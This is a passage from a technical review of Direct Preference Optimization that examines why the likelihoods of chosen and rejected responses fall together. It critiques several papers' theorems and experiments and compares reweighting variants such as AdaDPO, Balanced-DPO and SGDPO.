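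Their account also implies that the chosen response should suffer most after the rejected one has collapsed. By the equations, it can fall from the first step. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains a long run that allows a rough comparison. GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with these changes in the average log-probabilities:

| Epochs | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Chosen loss per unit of margin growth |
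|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | −33.3 | −75.6 | +42.3 | 0.79 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −27.8 | −102.4 | +74.6 | 0.37 |

The chosen responses lost less than half as much likelihood per unit of margin growth in the later period, when the rejected responses were already far less likely. Yan and colleagues' account suggests the opposite. The comparison isn't a clean test, because pairs with wide margins gradually stop contributing to the updates, so the two periods reflect different mixtures of pairs.

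Yan and colleagues support their account with a toy model, a three-layer network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Eight of the responses, four chosen and four rejected, started with a probability of 0.12 each, and the other two never appeared in the preference data. During DPO, the chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The derivative for the rejected probability grew sharply over the same period.

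This fall must have come from weights that several prompts share. Shared tokens can't have caused it, because each response in the toy model is a single output with no tokens. The loss alone can't have caused it either. Each prompt has one best response, which wins all its comparisons, so if each prompt had its own separate logits, every update would raise that response's logit and lower others, and its probability could only go up. The toy model therefore illustrates interference between pairs better than it illustrates a fading gradient.

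### A growing margin and a shrinking probability gap

The theorem of Jian and colleagues agrees with the equations above, but one of the corollaries they draw from it is wrong. It states that π(y_w | x) − π(y_l | x), the gap between the two plain probabilities, can never shrink in a DPO step. In the two-vector example, let the chosen response have a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.01. In units of C, their probabilities change by

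0.20 × (−0.2) = −0.040 for the chosen response

0.01 × (−2.8) = −0.028 for the rejected response.

The gap shrinks by 0.012, although the margin grows by 2.6. According to the corollary, the gap should have grown by at least 0.13. The error is in a step of the proof that replaces π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x) with the smaller quantity 2√(π(y_w | x)π(y_l | x)). The proof multiplies this quantity by s_w·s_l and subtracts the product. In the case that matters for a joint fall, s_w·s_l is positive. Subtracting less then makes the result larger, so the expression is no longer a lower bound and the corollary fails.

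Jian and colleagues' measurements also contradict the corollary. They took the positive log ratio of the two probability changes, described earlier, as support for it. But late in the run both probabilities were falling, so a positive logarithm means that the chosen response lost more probability than the rejected one and the gap between them was shrinking. Their comments on the theorem are also inconsistent, since they write in one place that the chosen probability falls by more and in another that the rejected one does. When both fall, the rejected response always has the larger drop in log-probability, but either response can have the larger drop in plain probability.

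According to a second theorem in the paper, when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to the output that is already most likely, an effect called squeezing. The proof assumes that changes in the probabilities of all other responses are negligible, so it establishes little beyond the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

Jian and colleagues also added a training penalty that applies whenever the score vector s_l is longer than s_w. They say the penalty is meant to keep the rejected response from becoming more likely, but that would require the opposite constraint, with s_l at least as long as s_w. The penalty instead discourages s_l from being longer than s_w, a condition that must hold for both responses to become less likely. They tested their full method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. It solved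 44.3% of the problems after SFT, 35.4% after SFT and DPO, and 49.3% after SFT and their method. The method also includes an SFT term that raises the chosen log-probability directly, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone.

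## What do training runs show?

In most runs where researchers tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, both fell, and the rejected response's fell further. But when Yan and colleagues trained models with 13 and 33 billion parameters, the chosen response became more likely in six of eight runs. The best-scoring model at each size came from one of the other two runs.

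### A toy network

Over 2,000 epochs of training in Yan and colleagues' toy network, described in the previous section, the chosen responses gained probability and then lost it again, while the probability of the rejected responses collapsed. Each preference pair consisted of the prompt's best response and another response drawn at random from the same batch.

Yan and colleagues plot the collapse on logarithmic axes that run down to 10⁻³⁸ for the probabilities and up to 10³⁸ for the loss derivative with respect to the rejected probability. The derivative grows as the rejected probability falls because it equals the saturation weight divided by that probability. Suppose that β is 0.1, the reference probabilities are equal, the chosen probability is 0.3 and the rejected one is 10⁻³⁸. The margin is then about 86 and the saturation weight about 0.000018, so the derivative is about 1.8 × 10³³.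 But the probability cancels in the parameter update, as shown earlier, so the coefficient on the rejected score vector has shrunk to about 0.000018, or 0.04% of its starting value.

The plotted curve is also an average over rejected responses, so the least likely one dominates it. The ends of the curves may be unreliable if the network used 32-bit arithmetic, because 10³⁸ and 10⁻³⁸ are close to the largest and smallest numbers that format can represent at full precision.

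The toy experiment can't show how often such a reversal happens in language models. Yan and colleagues say they designed it to amplify effects that are less pronounced in real training, which often makes only one pass over the data. They suggest thinking of each toy response as a token, since the same token comes up many times in one pass. The analogy is loose, because a token's probability depends on the text before it, and that text rarely repeats.

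A second toy experiment, in *Rethinking DPO*, used four prompts with four responses each, two of which never appeared in the preference data. DPO failed to suppress some of these unseen responses, most clearly for two of the four prompts.

### Small language models

*Gradient-Gated DPO* gives the most detailed measurements of ordinary DPO in a small language model. The run used Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, and about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, which the model saw five times. The log-probabilities on held-out prompts changed as follows:

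| Text | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Unrelated text | −27.55 |
| The model's own top-ranked output | +5.85 |

The margin grew by 14.45, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fell 2.2 times as far as those of the chosen ones. At that margin, the ratio of the loss derivatives for x₁ and x₂ is about 1 to 1.9 million. That ratio does not indicate how far the two log-probabilities moved.

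The third row is even harder to explain by the size of the loss derivatives. The unrelated texts included answers to other prompts, made-up sentences and strings of shuffled words, all scored as if they were responses to the prompt. The DPO loss for a pair depends only on that pair's two responses, so its derivative with respect to the probability or log-probability of any other response is zero. Yet the unrelated texts lost slightly more log-probability than the rejected responses. This drop must have come from the network's shared parameters and the softmax.

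The chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely, but their log-probability rose by 15.65 relative to the unrelated texts. DPO had made them more likely relative to most other text, but the text the model was already most likely to write had an even larger relative gain.

These figures are less exact than their two decimal places imply. The paper defines the chosen average to include several versions of each chosen response, including paraphrases and reformatted copies. An appendix reports a chosen change of only −4.84 for ordinary DPO with the same model and amount of training, and does not explain the difference. Both results show a fall, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

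Larger models in the same paper moved less:

| Model, trained on Anthropic-HH | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 |

On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B raised its chosen responses by 1.13, while Pythia-410M lowered them by 7.33. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ too much for size alone to explain the pattern, as the paper also concludes.

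The LLaMA-7B result is weak evidence that some models avoid the problem, because it had hardly learned the preferences. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.82 raises the modelled probability of the correct ordering from 50% to only 52%. The paper also reports that the saturation weight, averaged over held-out pairs, fell by 43.5% for Pythia-410M, 16.2% for Qwen1.5-7B and 3.7% for LLaMA-7B during the first 4,500 training examples. All the models had the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which may have been too low for LLaMA-7B. With more training, the probability of its chosen responses might have fallen too.

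The saturation weights also suggest that a vanished gradient isn't needed to explain the fall in the chosen response. In the Pythia run, the chosen responses had lost 11.90 by the end of training, when a pair with the average final margin would still have had 38% of its starting weight.

### Many passes over a few pairs

The language-model experiment in *Rethinking DPO* is more extreme. It trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 600 pairs. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate in the Pythia run. Under ordinary DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected ones falling more sharply, and the model's KL divergence from the reference model grew large.

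An appendix tracks the logarithm of the pair's combined probability, log(π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x)). This also declined, which the paper interprets as a shift of probability towards responses outside the data. That inference is correct because probabilities add up to 1, but two long responses have a minute combined probability to begin with. If both start at a log-probability of −200, reducing their probabilities to zero would free only about 10⁻⁸⁷ for other responses. Unseen responses can gain noticeably only if many responses besides the labelled two lose probability. The paper suggests that responses similar to the labelled ones do, but the combined probability of one pair doesn't measure this.

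Repetition lets a network fit each pair individually, and the loss then keeps widening margins that are already large. When Yan and colleagues trained a DPO model on mathematics problems for two epochs, it ranked every training pair correctly in the second epoch, and the training loss was very small. A run of 100 epochs therefore mostly shows how DPO behaves after the model has fitted its data. It shows that the probabilities of both responses can keep falling under these conditions, but not how far they would fall in a single pass over a large dataset. The experiment also has only one run per method, so it gives no estimate of how much the result varies.

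### A larger model and a single pass

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew, so the joint fall does not require a very small model or repeated data. However, the run used QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains only small matrices added to it. Training all the parameters could change the lengths and overlap of the score vectors.

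Chen and colleagues also tested the condition from the previous section by comparing the likelihoods with the score vectors during training. For DPO, the chosen response's likelihood should fall when ρ‖s_l‖ exceeds ‖s_w‖. In runs with Pythia-2.8B, DPO frequently lowered the likelihoods of both responses, and the unwanted changes often occurred when the condition held or nearly held. To save computation, they estimated the vectors' lengths from the last trainable layers only. On Mistral-7B, this estimate closely followed the one based on all trainable parameters.

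Some of the DPO-trained Mistral model's benchmark scores are suspicious. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test whose questions mostly have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Models trained with most other losses scored about 60%. Yet on GSM8K, a mathematics test, the DPO model scored 37.6%, as good as their results. A model that had lost its general abilities would be unlikely to do so well at mathematics, so the evaluation may have been faulty. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the joint fall damaged the model, though the likelihood curves don't depend on them.

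### Responses from the model and from elsewhere

Yan and colleagues argue that how badly DPO works depends on where the responses come from. If the model being trained produced the rejected response, that response starts out fairly likely, and by their account it takes longer to fall to the very low probabilities at which DPO no longer controls the probability of the chosen response.

The first test used the toy network, where a starting probability of 0.12 represented an on-policy response and 0.02 an off-policy one. Of the four combinations, having both responses on-policy worked best. The probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and the unseen responses gained little.

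The head start seems too small to account for this. Going from 0.12 to 0.02 lowers a log-probability by 1.8, whereas going from 0.12 to 10⁻³⁸ lowers it by 85. The toy example also changes the starting probability of the two unseen responses, which share 0.04 when all eight labelled responses start at 0.12 and 0.84 when all eight start at 0.02. In the second case, the unseen responses are by far the most likely from the start, which by itself makes them more likely to absorb any probability the others lose.

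Yan and colleagues ran their language-model test on MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems with written solutions. The 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, using the dataset's solution as a guide. After they removed problems whose answers were all good or all bad, 5,826 on-policy pairs remained. For off-policy data, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as rejected ones. They trained for one epoch with β = 0.1.

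GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 MATH problems and 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, a dataset the models hadn't trained on. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, both tests | 33B, both tests | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
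| Off-policy / on-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The 13B scores fit their account. Entirely on-policy data gave the best model, entirely off-policy data gave the worst, and the two mixtures, in which only one response was off-policy, came in between. At 33B, however, the entirely off-policy data beat both mixtures and came within a point of the entirely on-policy data. The averages for both models still agree with Yan and colleagues' conclusion that any off-policy data weakens DPO.

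The last two columns show that the models differ mainly on SuperCLUE-Math. On MATH, all four 33B models improved and scored within 1.7 points of one another. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, so their order there means little. On SuperCLUE-Math, the mixtures' scores fell, ending five to eight points below the other two. Perhaps pairing responses from different kinds of source teaches the model to recognise a source's style, which carries over badly to new problems. But the entirely off-policy pairs also combined two sources, textbook solutions and Qwen answers, without causing this decline.

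Another weakness of the 13B result, which shows the clearer ordering, is that none of its data was strictly on-policy. Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's answers because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. They consider these answers approximately on-policy, since both models had the same earlier training data. Before DPO, though, the chosen answers had an average log-probability of −0.36 per token under the 33B model and −0.92 under the 13B model, which correspond to average token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40.

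### Which likelihoods moved

An appendix by Yan and colleagues gives the average log-probability per token before and after training. The changes were:

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| On-policy / off-policy | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
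| Off-policy / off-policy | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The chosen responses lost probability only when both responses were on-policy, and those runs scored highest. In the other six runs, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as DPO's designers intended. For this task at least, a falling chosen log-probability didn't indicate a worse model. The drop may have been harmless because the probability went to other correct solutions, but Yan and colleagues didn't measure where it went.

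They attribute the success of on-policy data to the slow fall of the rejected response, which did fall most slowly in the two on-policy runs. But everything else moved slowly in those runs too. The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities widened by only 0.009 per token at 13B, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 in the other runs. Two answers that the same model writes to the same problem probably have similar score vectors, which largely cancel in s_w − s_l. Relative to how much the gap widened, the rejected response fell furthest in the on-policy runs.

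The remaining runs don't support the explanation either. At 13B, the rejected response fell fastest when only the chosen response was off-policy, yet that model scored highest of the three trained with off-policy data. The model with the slowest fall of the three scored lowest. So a slower fall doesn't predict better performance once the entirely on-policy runs are excluded.

In seven of the eight runs, the rejected response's log-probability changed more than the chosen one's. In the exception, a 33B run, the chosen responses were textbook solutions with an average token probability of 0.24, while the rejected ones were the model's own answers, which averaged 0.70. The chosen log-probability rose by more than twice as much as the rejected one fell. When the sources were reversed, the rejected responses were the unlikely ones, and almost all the change came from the fall in their log-probability.

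This is expected if unlikely tokens have longer score vectors. The ratio of plain probabilities also predicts the right direction here, but for responses of 200 tokens it would be many orders of magnitude larger than 2, not about 2. Neither explanation accounts for the corresponding 13B run, where the chosen tokens were also less likely than the rejected ones (average probabilities of 0.19 and 0.40) but the rejected log-probability moved six times as far. Overlap between the score vectors and updates from other pairs may have outweighed the difference in vector length.

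### Do both halves of the data matter equally?

The four combinations differ in quality as well as source, because textbook solutions are correct and a weak model's answers often aren't. Two studies from 2025 test how much a model gains from better chosen or better rejected responses. They measure the quality of the trained models' answers, not the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses.

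Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with better ones. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, had it write several responses to each prompt, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO on the improved data produced a model that won 52.7% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data. They then repeated the procedure, sampling from the improved model and training it further. The new model won 52.1% of comparisons with its predecessor and 58.6% with the first model.

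The gains are small, and the three win rates aren't very consistent with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two imply a win rate of about 54.8% for the last comparison. The new chosen responses were also closer to on-policy than the originals, and the final model had an extra round of training. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure helps, but not that quality alone explains the improvement.

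Kim and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on a simplified policy that adds normally distributed noise to a linear prediction. In that model, picking one of the two responses as the best of several samples can strengthen the gradient and increase the curvature of the loss. The advantage is greatest while the policy is far from its target. This supports better sampling early in training, but the model has no tokens, so it leaves out the token overlap that makes the probabilities of both responses fall together.

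Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They began with the same kind of Llama model and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. In one set of runs, the chosen response was always the best and the rejected one varied. In the other, the rejected response was always the worst and the chosen one varied. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 scores of the models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. In this benchmark, a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, and the scores are corrected for length.

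| Varied response | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, with the best response as chosen | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen, with the worst response as rejected | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the largest differences were 5.7 and 1.7 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response dominates and that the quality of the rejected one shows no consistent trend. On UltraFeedback, however, the score on this benchmark fell with every improvement in the rejected response.

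In the second row, the gap in quality between the two responses widens as the chosen one improves, so either change could be responsible. Pan and colleagues built further datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two, and found that the absolute quality of the responses mattered far more than the gap. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap about the same increased the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen responses fixed and widening the gap with worse rejected ones increased it by only 0.8 to 1.4.

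These results are hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' conclusion that DPO teaches a model too much about poor responses and too little about good ones. If the model learned mainly from rejected responses, changing them should have had a larger effect than changing the chosen ones. Chosen responses can evidently shape the model's behaviour even when training makes their exact wording less likely. This may be because other responses with the same good qualities become more likely, as the similar response did in Kim and colleagues' one-step experiment.

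### Why chosen responses might matter more

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, p_w and p_l:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x))^(1/β)

The formula itself treats the two distributions symmetrically. With β = 0.1, doubling p_w for a response multiplies its unnormalised probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and so does halving p_l. They argue that an asymmetry arises because chosen responses determine where the policy can put its probability. Where p_w is tiny compared with p_l, the optimal policy gives a response almost no probability, and raising or lowering p_l somewhat changes little.

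A second result concerns training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes a new rejected response at every step. The average score vector of responses sampled from a model is zero:

Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

As long as β times the margin is small, the saturation weight is close to β/2 for every pair. The rejected half of the update then averages out, leaving an SFT step on the chosen response. The next term in the approximation is a weak KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. In this setting, DPO should raise the average chosen log-probability. Once the margins become large, the weights differ between pairs and the rejected half no longer averages out exactly. It also doesn't average out if the rejected response is selected for being bad, as it was by GPT-4 in Yan and colleagues' work.

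To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues compared this form of DPO with continued SFT on the same chosen responses. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. After training on Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Results on four other benchmarks were also close, though DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons overall. The rejected responses seem to have added a little, but most of the benefit came from the chosen ones.

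In real networks, DPO changes the probability even of responses that never occur in the preference data, contrary to another of their theorems. In the Pythia run, the unrelated texts never appeared as responses to the prompts on which the researchers scored them, yet they lost more log-probability than the rejected responses. The theorem doesn't include the shared parameters and softmax denominator that also make likelihood displacement possible.

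Pan and colleagues also mixed on-policy responses into UltraFeedback data. With high-quality chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Making 20% of the data on-policy brought no further gain in either case. On-policy data helped, as it did for Yan and colleagues, but it didn't make up for low-quality chosen responses.

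## What happens when the two responses are given different weights?

Several research groups have changed DPO so that the chosen response gets more weight than the rejected one. Their results help to test the explanations for the lopsided outcome, which call for very different corrections. To make the loss equally sensitive to both probabilities, the weights may have to differ by many orders of magnitude. By the equations for the score vectors, a modest difference is often enough to stop the chosen response from losing probability. (Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response, as DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL do, is another route.)

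### The range in which the responses part

If d_w and d_l can differ, a small step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l s_w·s_l for the chosen response

d_w s_w·s_l − d_l‖s_l‖² for the rejected response.

The first expression must not be negative and the second must not be positive. If the cosine ρ between the score vectors is positive, this requires

ρ‖s_w‖ / ‖s_l‖ ≤ d_l/d_w ≤ ‖s_w‖ / (ρ‖s_l‖).

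Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band, though they write it for the inverse ratio, d_w/d_l. Above the upper limit both responses become less likely, and below the lower limit both become more likely. For the earlier example, with score vectors of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the band runs from 0.30 to 0.83. With d_w set to 1, the changes are:

| d_l/d_w | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
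|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.83 | 0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.30 | +0.64 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 0.2 | +0.76 | +0.4 | +0.36 |

Lowering DPO's ratio from 1 to 0.5 brings it inside the band, but the margin then grows less than half as fast.

The upper limit is 1/ρ² times the lower one, where ρ is the cosine. That factor is 2.8 for a cosine of 0.6 but only 1.2 for a cosine of 0.9, so a fixed ratio is unlikely to suit every pair in a dataset of similar responses. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive ratio works. Even when the ratio is between the limits, updates from other pairs can make the chosen response less likely.

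Chen and colleagues aim for the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, where d_l/d_w equals ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖ and the chosen and rejected parts of the update are equally long. In the example, this ratio is 0.5. The rejected log-probability still falls twice as far as the chosen one rises, so stronger suppression does not prove that the weights are wrong.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, measures the lengths of the two score vectors during training and rescales the weights to reach the middle of the band. In the example, it would multiply d_w by √2 and divide d_l by √2. The method rescales the weights with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradient changes but the value of the loss does not. Measurements from single pairs are noisy, so the method uses running averages. As a result, the correction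 fits a typical pair better than an unusual one. With reward calibration, training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

The likelihoods moved largely as predicted. In calibrated runs, the chosen response more often kept its probability while the rejected one became less likely, usually after a short early phase. CPO, a DPO variant with an added likelihood term for the chosen response, often gave that response so much weight that both responses became more likely. In those cases, calibration worked in the other direction and reduced the chosen response's relative weight.

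The effect on the models' abilities was much less consistent. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks. DDRO, unlike the other losses, has a separate term for each response.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
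| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 45.30 | 45.31 |

The two large gains are measured against baselines that may be unreliable. The DPO baseline is the Mistral run whose low ARC score suggested a possible evaluation fault. The DDRO baseline matches it to two decimal places on three of the six tests, which is unlikely for two working models trained with different losses. The DDRO model also solved none of the mathematics problems, so it may have collapsed. Calibration may have prevented a collapse, but these figures can't show how much it improves a working DPO model. The Qwen result suggests that the benefit is small.

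On Pythia-2.8B, calibration raised DPO's score on the science test ARC from 34.0% to 37.1%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points on each score. In open-ended answers, the calibrated DPO model won 70.6% of comparisons with its baseline. This win rate is the strongest sign of better quality, but the run used a learning rate over 300 times that of the Mistral runs, which may have caused more damage for calibration to repair.

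### AdaDPO

*AdaDPO* starts from the other explanation. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues want the loss to have equally large derivatives for the two probabilities. They replace β with two coefficients, β_w for the chosen response and β_l for the rejected one:

L = −log σ(β_w log x₁ − β_l log x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are again the two probabilities divided by their reference values. The derivative for the chosen probability is proportional to β_w/π(y_w | x), and the derivative for the rejected one to β_l/π(y_l | x). They are equal in size if

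β_w/β_l = π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x).

AdaDPO keeps β_l = β and multiplies β by this ratio to get β_w. A stop-gradient prevents the ratio from contributing to the gradient. A second version uses x₁/x₂ instead, which balances the derivatives for x₁ and x₂.

Making the derivatives with respect to the two probabilities equal requires unequal weights on the log-probabilities. For the pair with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, d_w becomes five times d_l. In the independent-logit model, the chosen logit then rises by 5δ when the rejected logit falls by δ. The chosen probability rises by 0.452δ and the rejected one falls by 0.030δ. The ratio of these changes is about 15, compared with 4.3 under DPO, so balancing the derivatives makes the changes in probability less equal.

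The exact coefficient would be unusable for whole responses. In the second version it equals e^m, so at a margin of 15 the chosen response would get 3.3 million times the weight of the rejected one. The main experiments therefore use average log-ratios per token and cap the coefficient at 2β. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a margin of 15 gives e^0.15, or 1.16, and the cap takes effect only when the margin reaches 69.

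This makes training more stable, but it gives up nearly all of the intended correction. At a margin of 15, the derivatives for x₁ and x₂ still have a ratio of about 1 to 2.8 million, compared with 1 to 3.3 million for DPO. For responses of equal length, the method does balance the derivatives for the average ratio per token. In practice, AdaDPO is DPO with somewhat more weight on the chosen response once the model ranks a pair correctly.

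Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and AdaDPO, using four learning rates and four values of β. The table compares each method's best results.

| Benchmark | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled wins | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw wins | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard, wins | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

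The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.8 points, so the lead in the first row could be due to chance. More persuasively, AdaDPO had the better length-controlled result in 13 of the 16 settings, although all the settings share the same dataset and test questions. It was ahead on raw wins in only 9 of the 16. The difference on Arena-Hard isn't statistically significant, and the one on MT-Bench is negligible.

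A test of the cap is more revealing. With β = 0.01, the length-controlled win rate changed as follows:

| Cap on β_w/β | Length-controlled wins |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% |
| 2.5 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% |

A higher cap lets the coefficient get closer to the value that would balance the derivatives, but results mostly got worse when the cap was raised above 2. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues call performance robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the drop from 2 to 2.5 is almost twice AdaDPO's best-case lead over DPO. They attribute the poor results at high caps to instability, which would explain why full balance can't be used but gives no reason to make balance the goal.

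They also report nearly identical results whether the coefficient balances the derivatives with respect to the plain probabilities or with respect to x₁ and x₂. The imbalance in one pair of derivatives can differ enormously from the imbalance in the other, even for the same two responses, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on cancelling either one exactly.

### Balanced-DPO

Ma and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2025. They noted that full correction needs a weight roughly proportional to π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x), which often makes the gradient too large for stable training. Their simplest method multiplies the chosen weight by 1 plus the logarithm of that ratio, and clips the logarithm to a narrow range. In their main language-model experiment, the clipping capped the multiplier at 1.3.

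They tried two forms of clipping. The asymmetric form uses the lower bound mentioned earlier, which keeps the multiplier at 1 or above. The symmetric form balances the derivatives better because it also lowers the multiplier, to a minimum of about 0.77, when the chosen response is the less likely one.

Their final method, Balanced-DPO, uses the coefficients βλ and β(1 − λ) for the chosen and rejected responses, where

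λ = log π(y_l | x) / (log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)).

If the chosen response has a log-probability of −55 and the rejected one −70, λ is 0.56 and the chosen response gets 1.27 times the weight of the rejected one. This only changes the ratio of the probability derivatives from 1 to 3.3 million to 1 to 2.6 million. The weights also depend on length. If a long chosen response has a log-probability of −100 and a short rejected one −50, the rejected response gets twice the weight.

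Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety. Separate models scored the answers:

| Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.69 | −1.94 | 68.2% |
| Simple method, asymmetric | −0.21 | −2.55 | 77.7% |
| Simple method, symmetric | −0.81 | −1.82 | 67.6% |
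| Balanced-DPO | +0.78 | −4.13 | 86.2% |

The symmetric form did slightly worse than DPO, although it corrects the imbalance in both directions. The asymmetric form did better, although it leaves the imbalance alone whenever the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one. This suggests that the improvement comes from putting extra weight on chosen responses rather than from balance. However, Ma and colleagues attribute the symmetric form's result to unstable training, and it was the best of all their methods in a small synthetic task.

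Balanced-DPO's larger gain has another possible cause. Its two coefficients add up to β rather than DPO's 2β, so it halves β on average. This slows the saturation of well-ranked pairs and allows more drift from the reference model. A DPO run with half the β would have separated this effect from that of the unequal weights. On Anthropic-HH the gains were smaller, with safe answers rising from 78.3% to 81.9% and helpfulness from 1.38 to 1.45.

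### SGDPO

*SGDPO* changes the weights indirectly. Zhu and colleagues add a "pilot" term that compares each response with a random selection of tokens from the other one, instead of with the whole of it. Let y₁ and y₂ be the policy-to-reference ratios for the tokens selected from the chosen and rejected responses. Apart from constant factors, the weights become

d_w ∝ σ(−β(log x₁ − log y₂))

d_l ∝ σ(−β(log y₁ − log x₂)).

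Suppose the chosen log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 20, the declines are spread evenly over responses of equal length, and the selection contains 60% of the tokens. Then log y₁ is −3 and log y₂ is −12. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.33 for the chosen response and 0.15 for the rejected one, whereas DPO would use 0.18 for both. The chosen response's weight saturates later because it takes into account only part of the rejected response's decline.

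On MT-Bench, SGDPO beat DPO with all four models that Zhu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. SGDPO scored 8.14 to DPO's 7.82 with Llama-3.1 Instruct, 7.44 to 6.85 with the Llama-3.1 base model, 8.36 to 8.21 with Qwen-2 Instruct, and 7.67 to 7.43 with the Qwen-2 base model. They chose the share of selected tokens that worked best for each model, which probably inflates the gains. With both Llama models, DPO scored below the SFT model it started from.

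The results for the Llama base model fit the intended mechanism poorly. As the share of selected tokens grew from 60% to 90%, the final implicit rewards of both responses fell. If protecting the likelihoods improved the answers, 90% should have been the worst of these settings, but it gave the best score. At 100%, two equally long responses get the same weight, as in DPO, yet SGDPO still scored 3% higher than DPO.

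### A smaller coefficient for the rejected response

The simplest change is to multiply the rejected log-ratio by a constant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

L = −log σ(β log x₁ − fβ log x₂)

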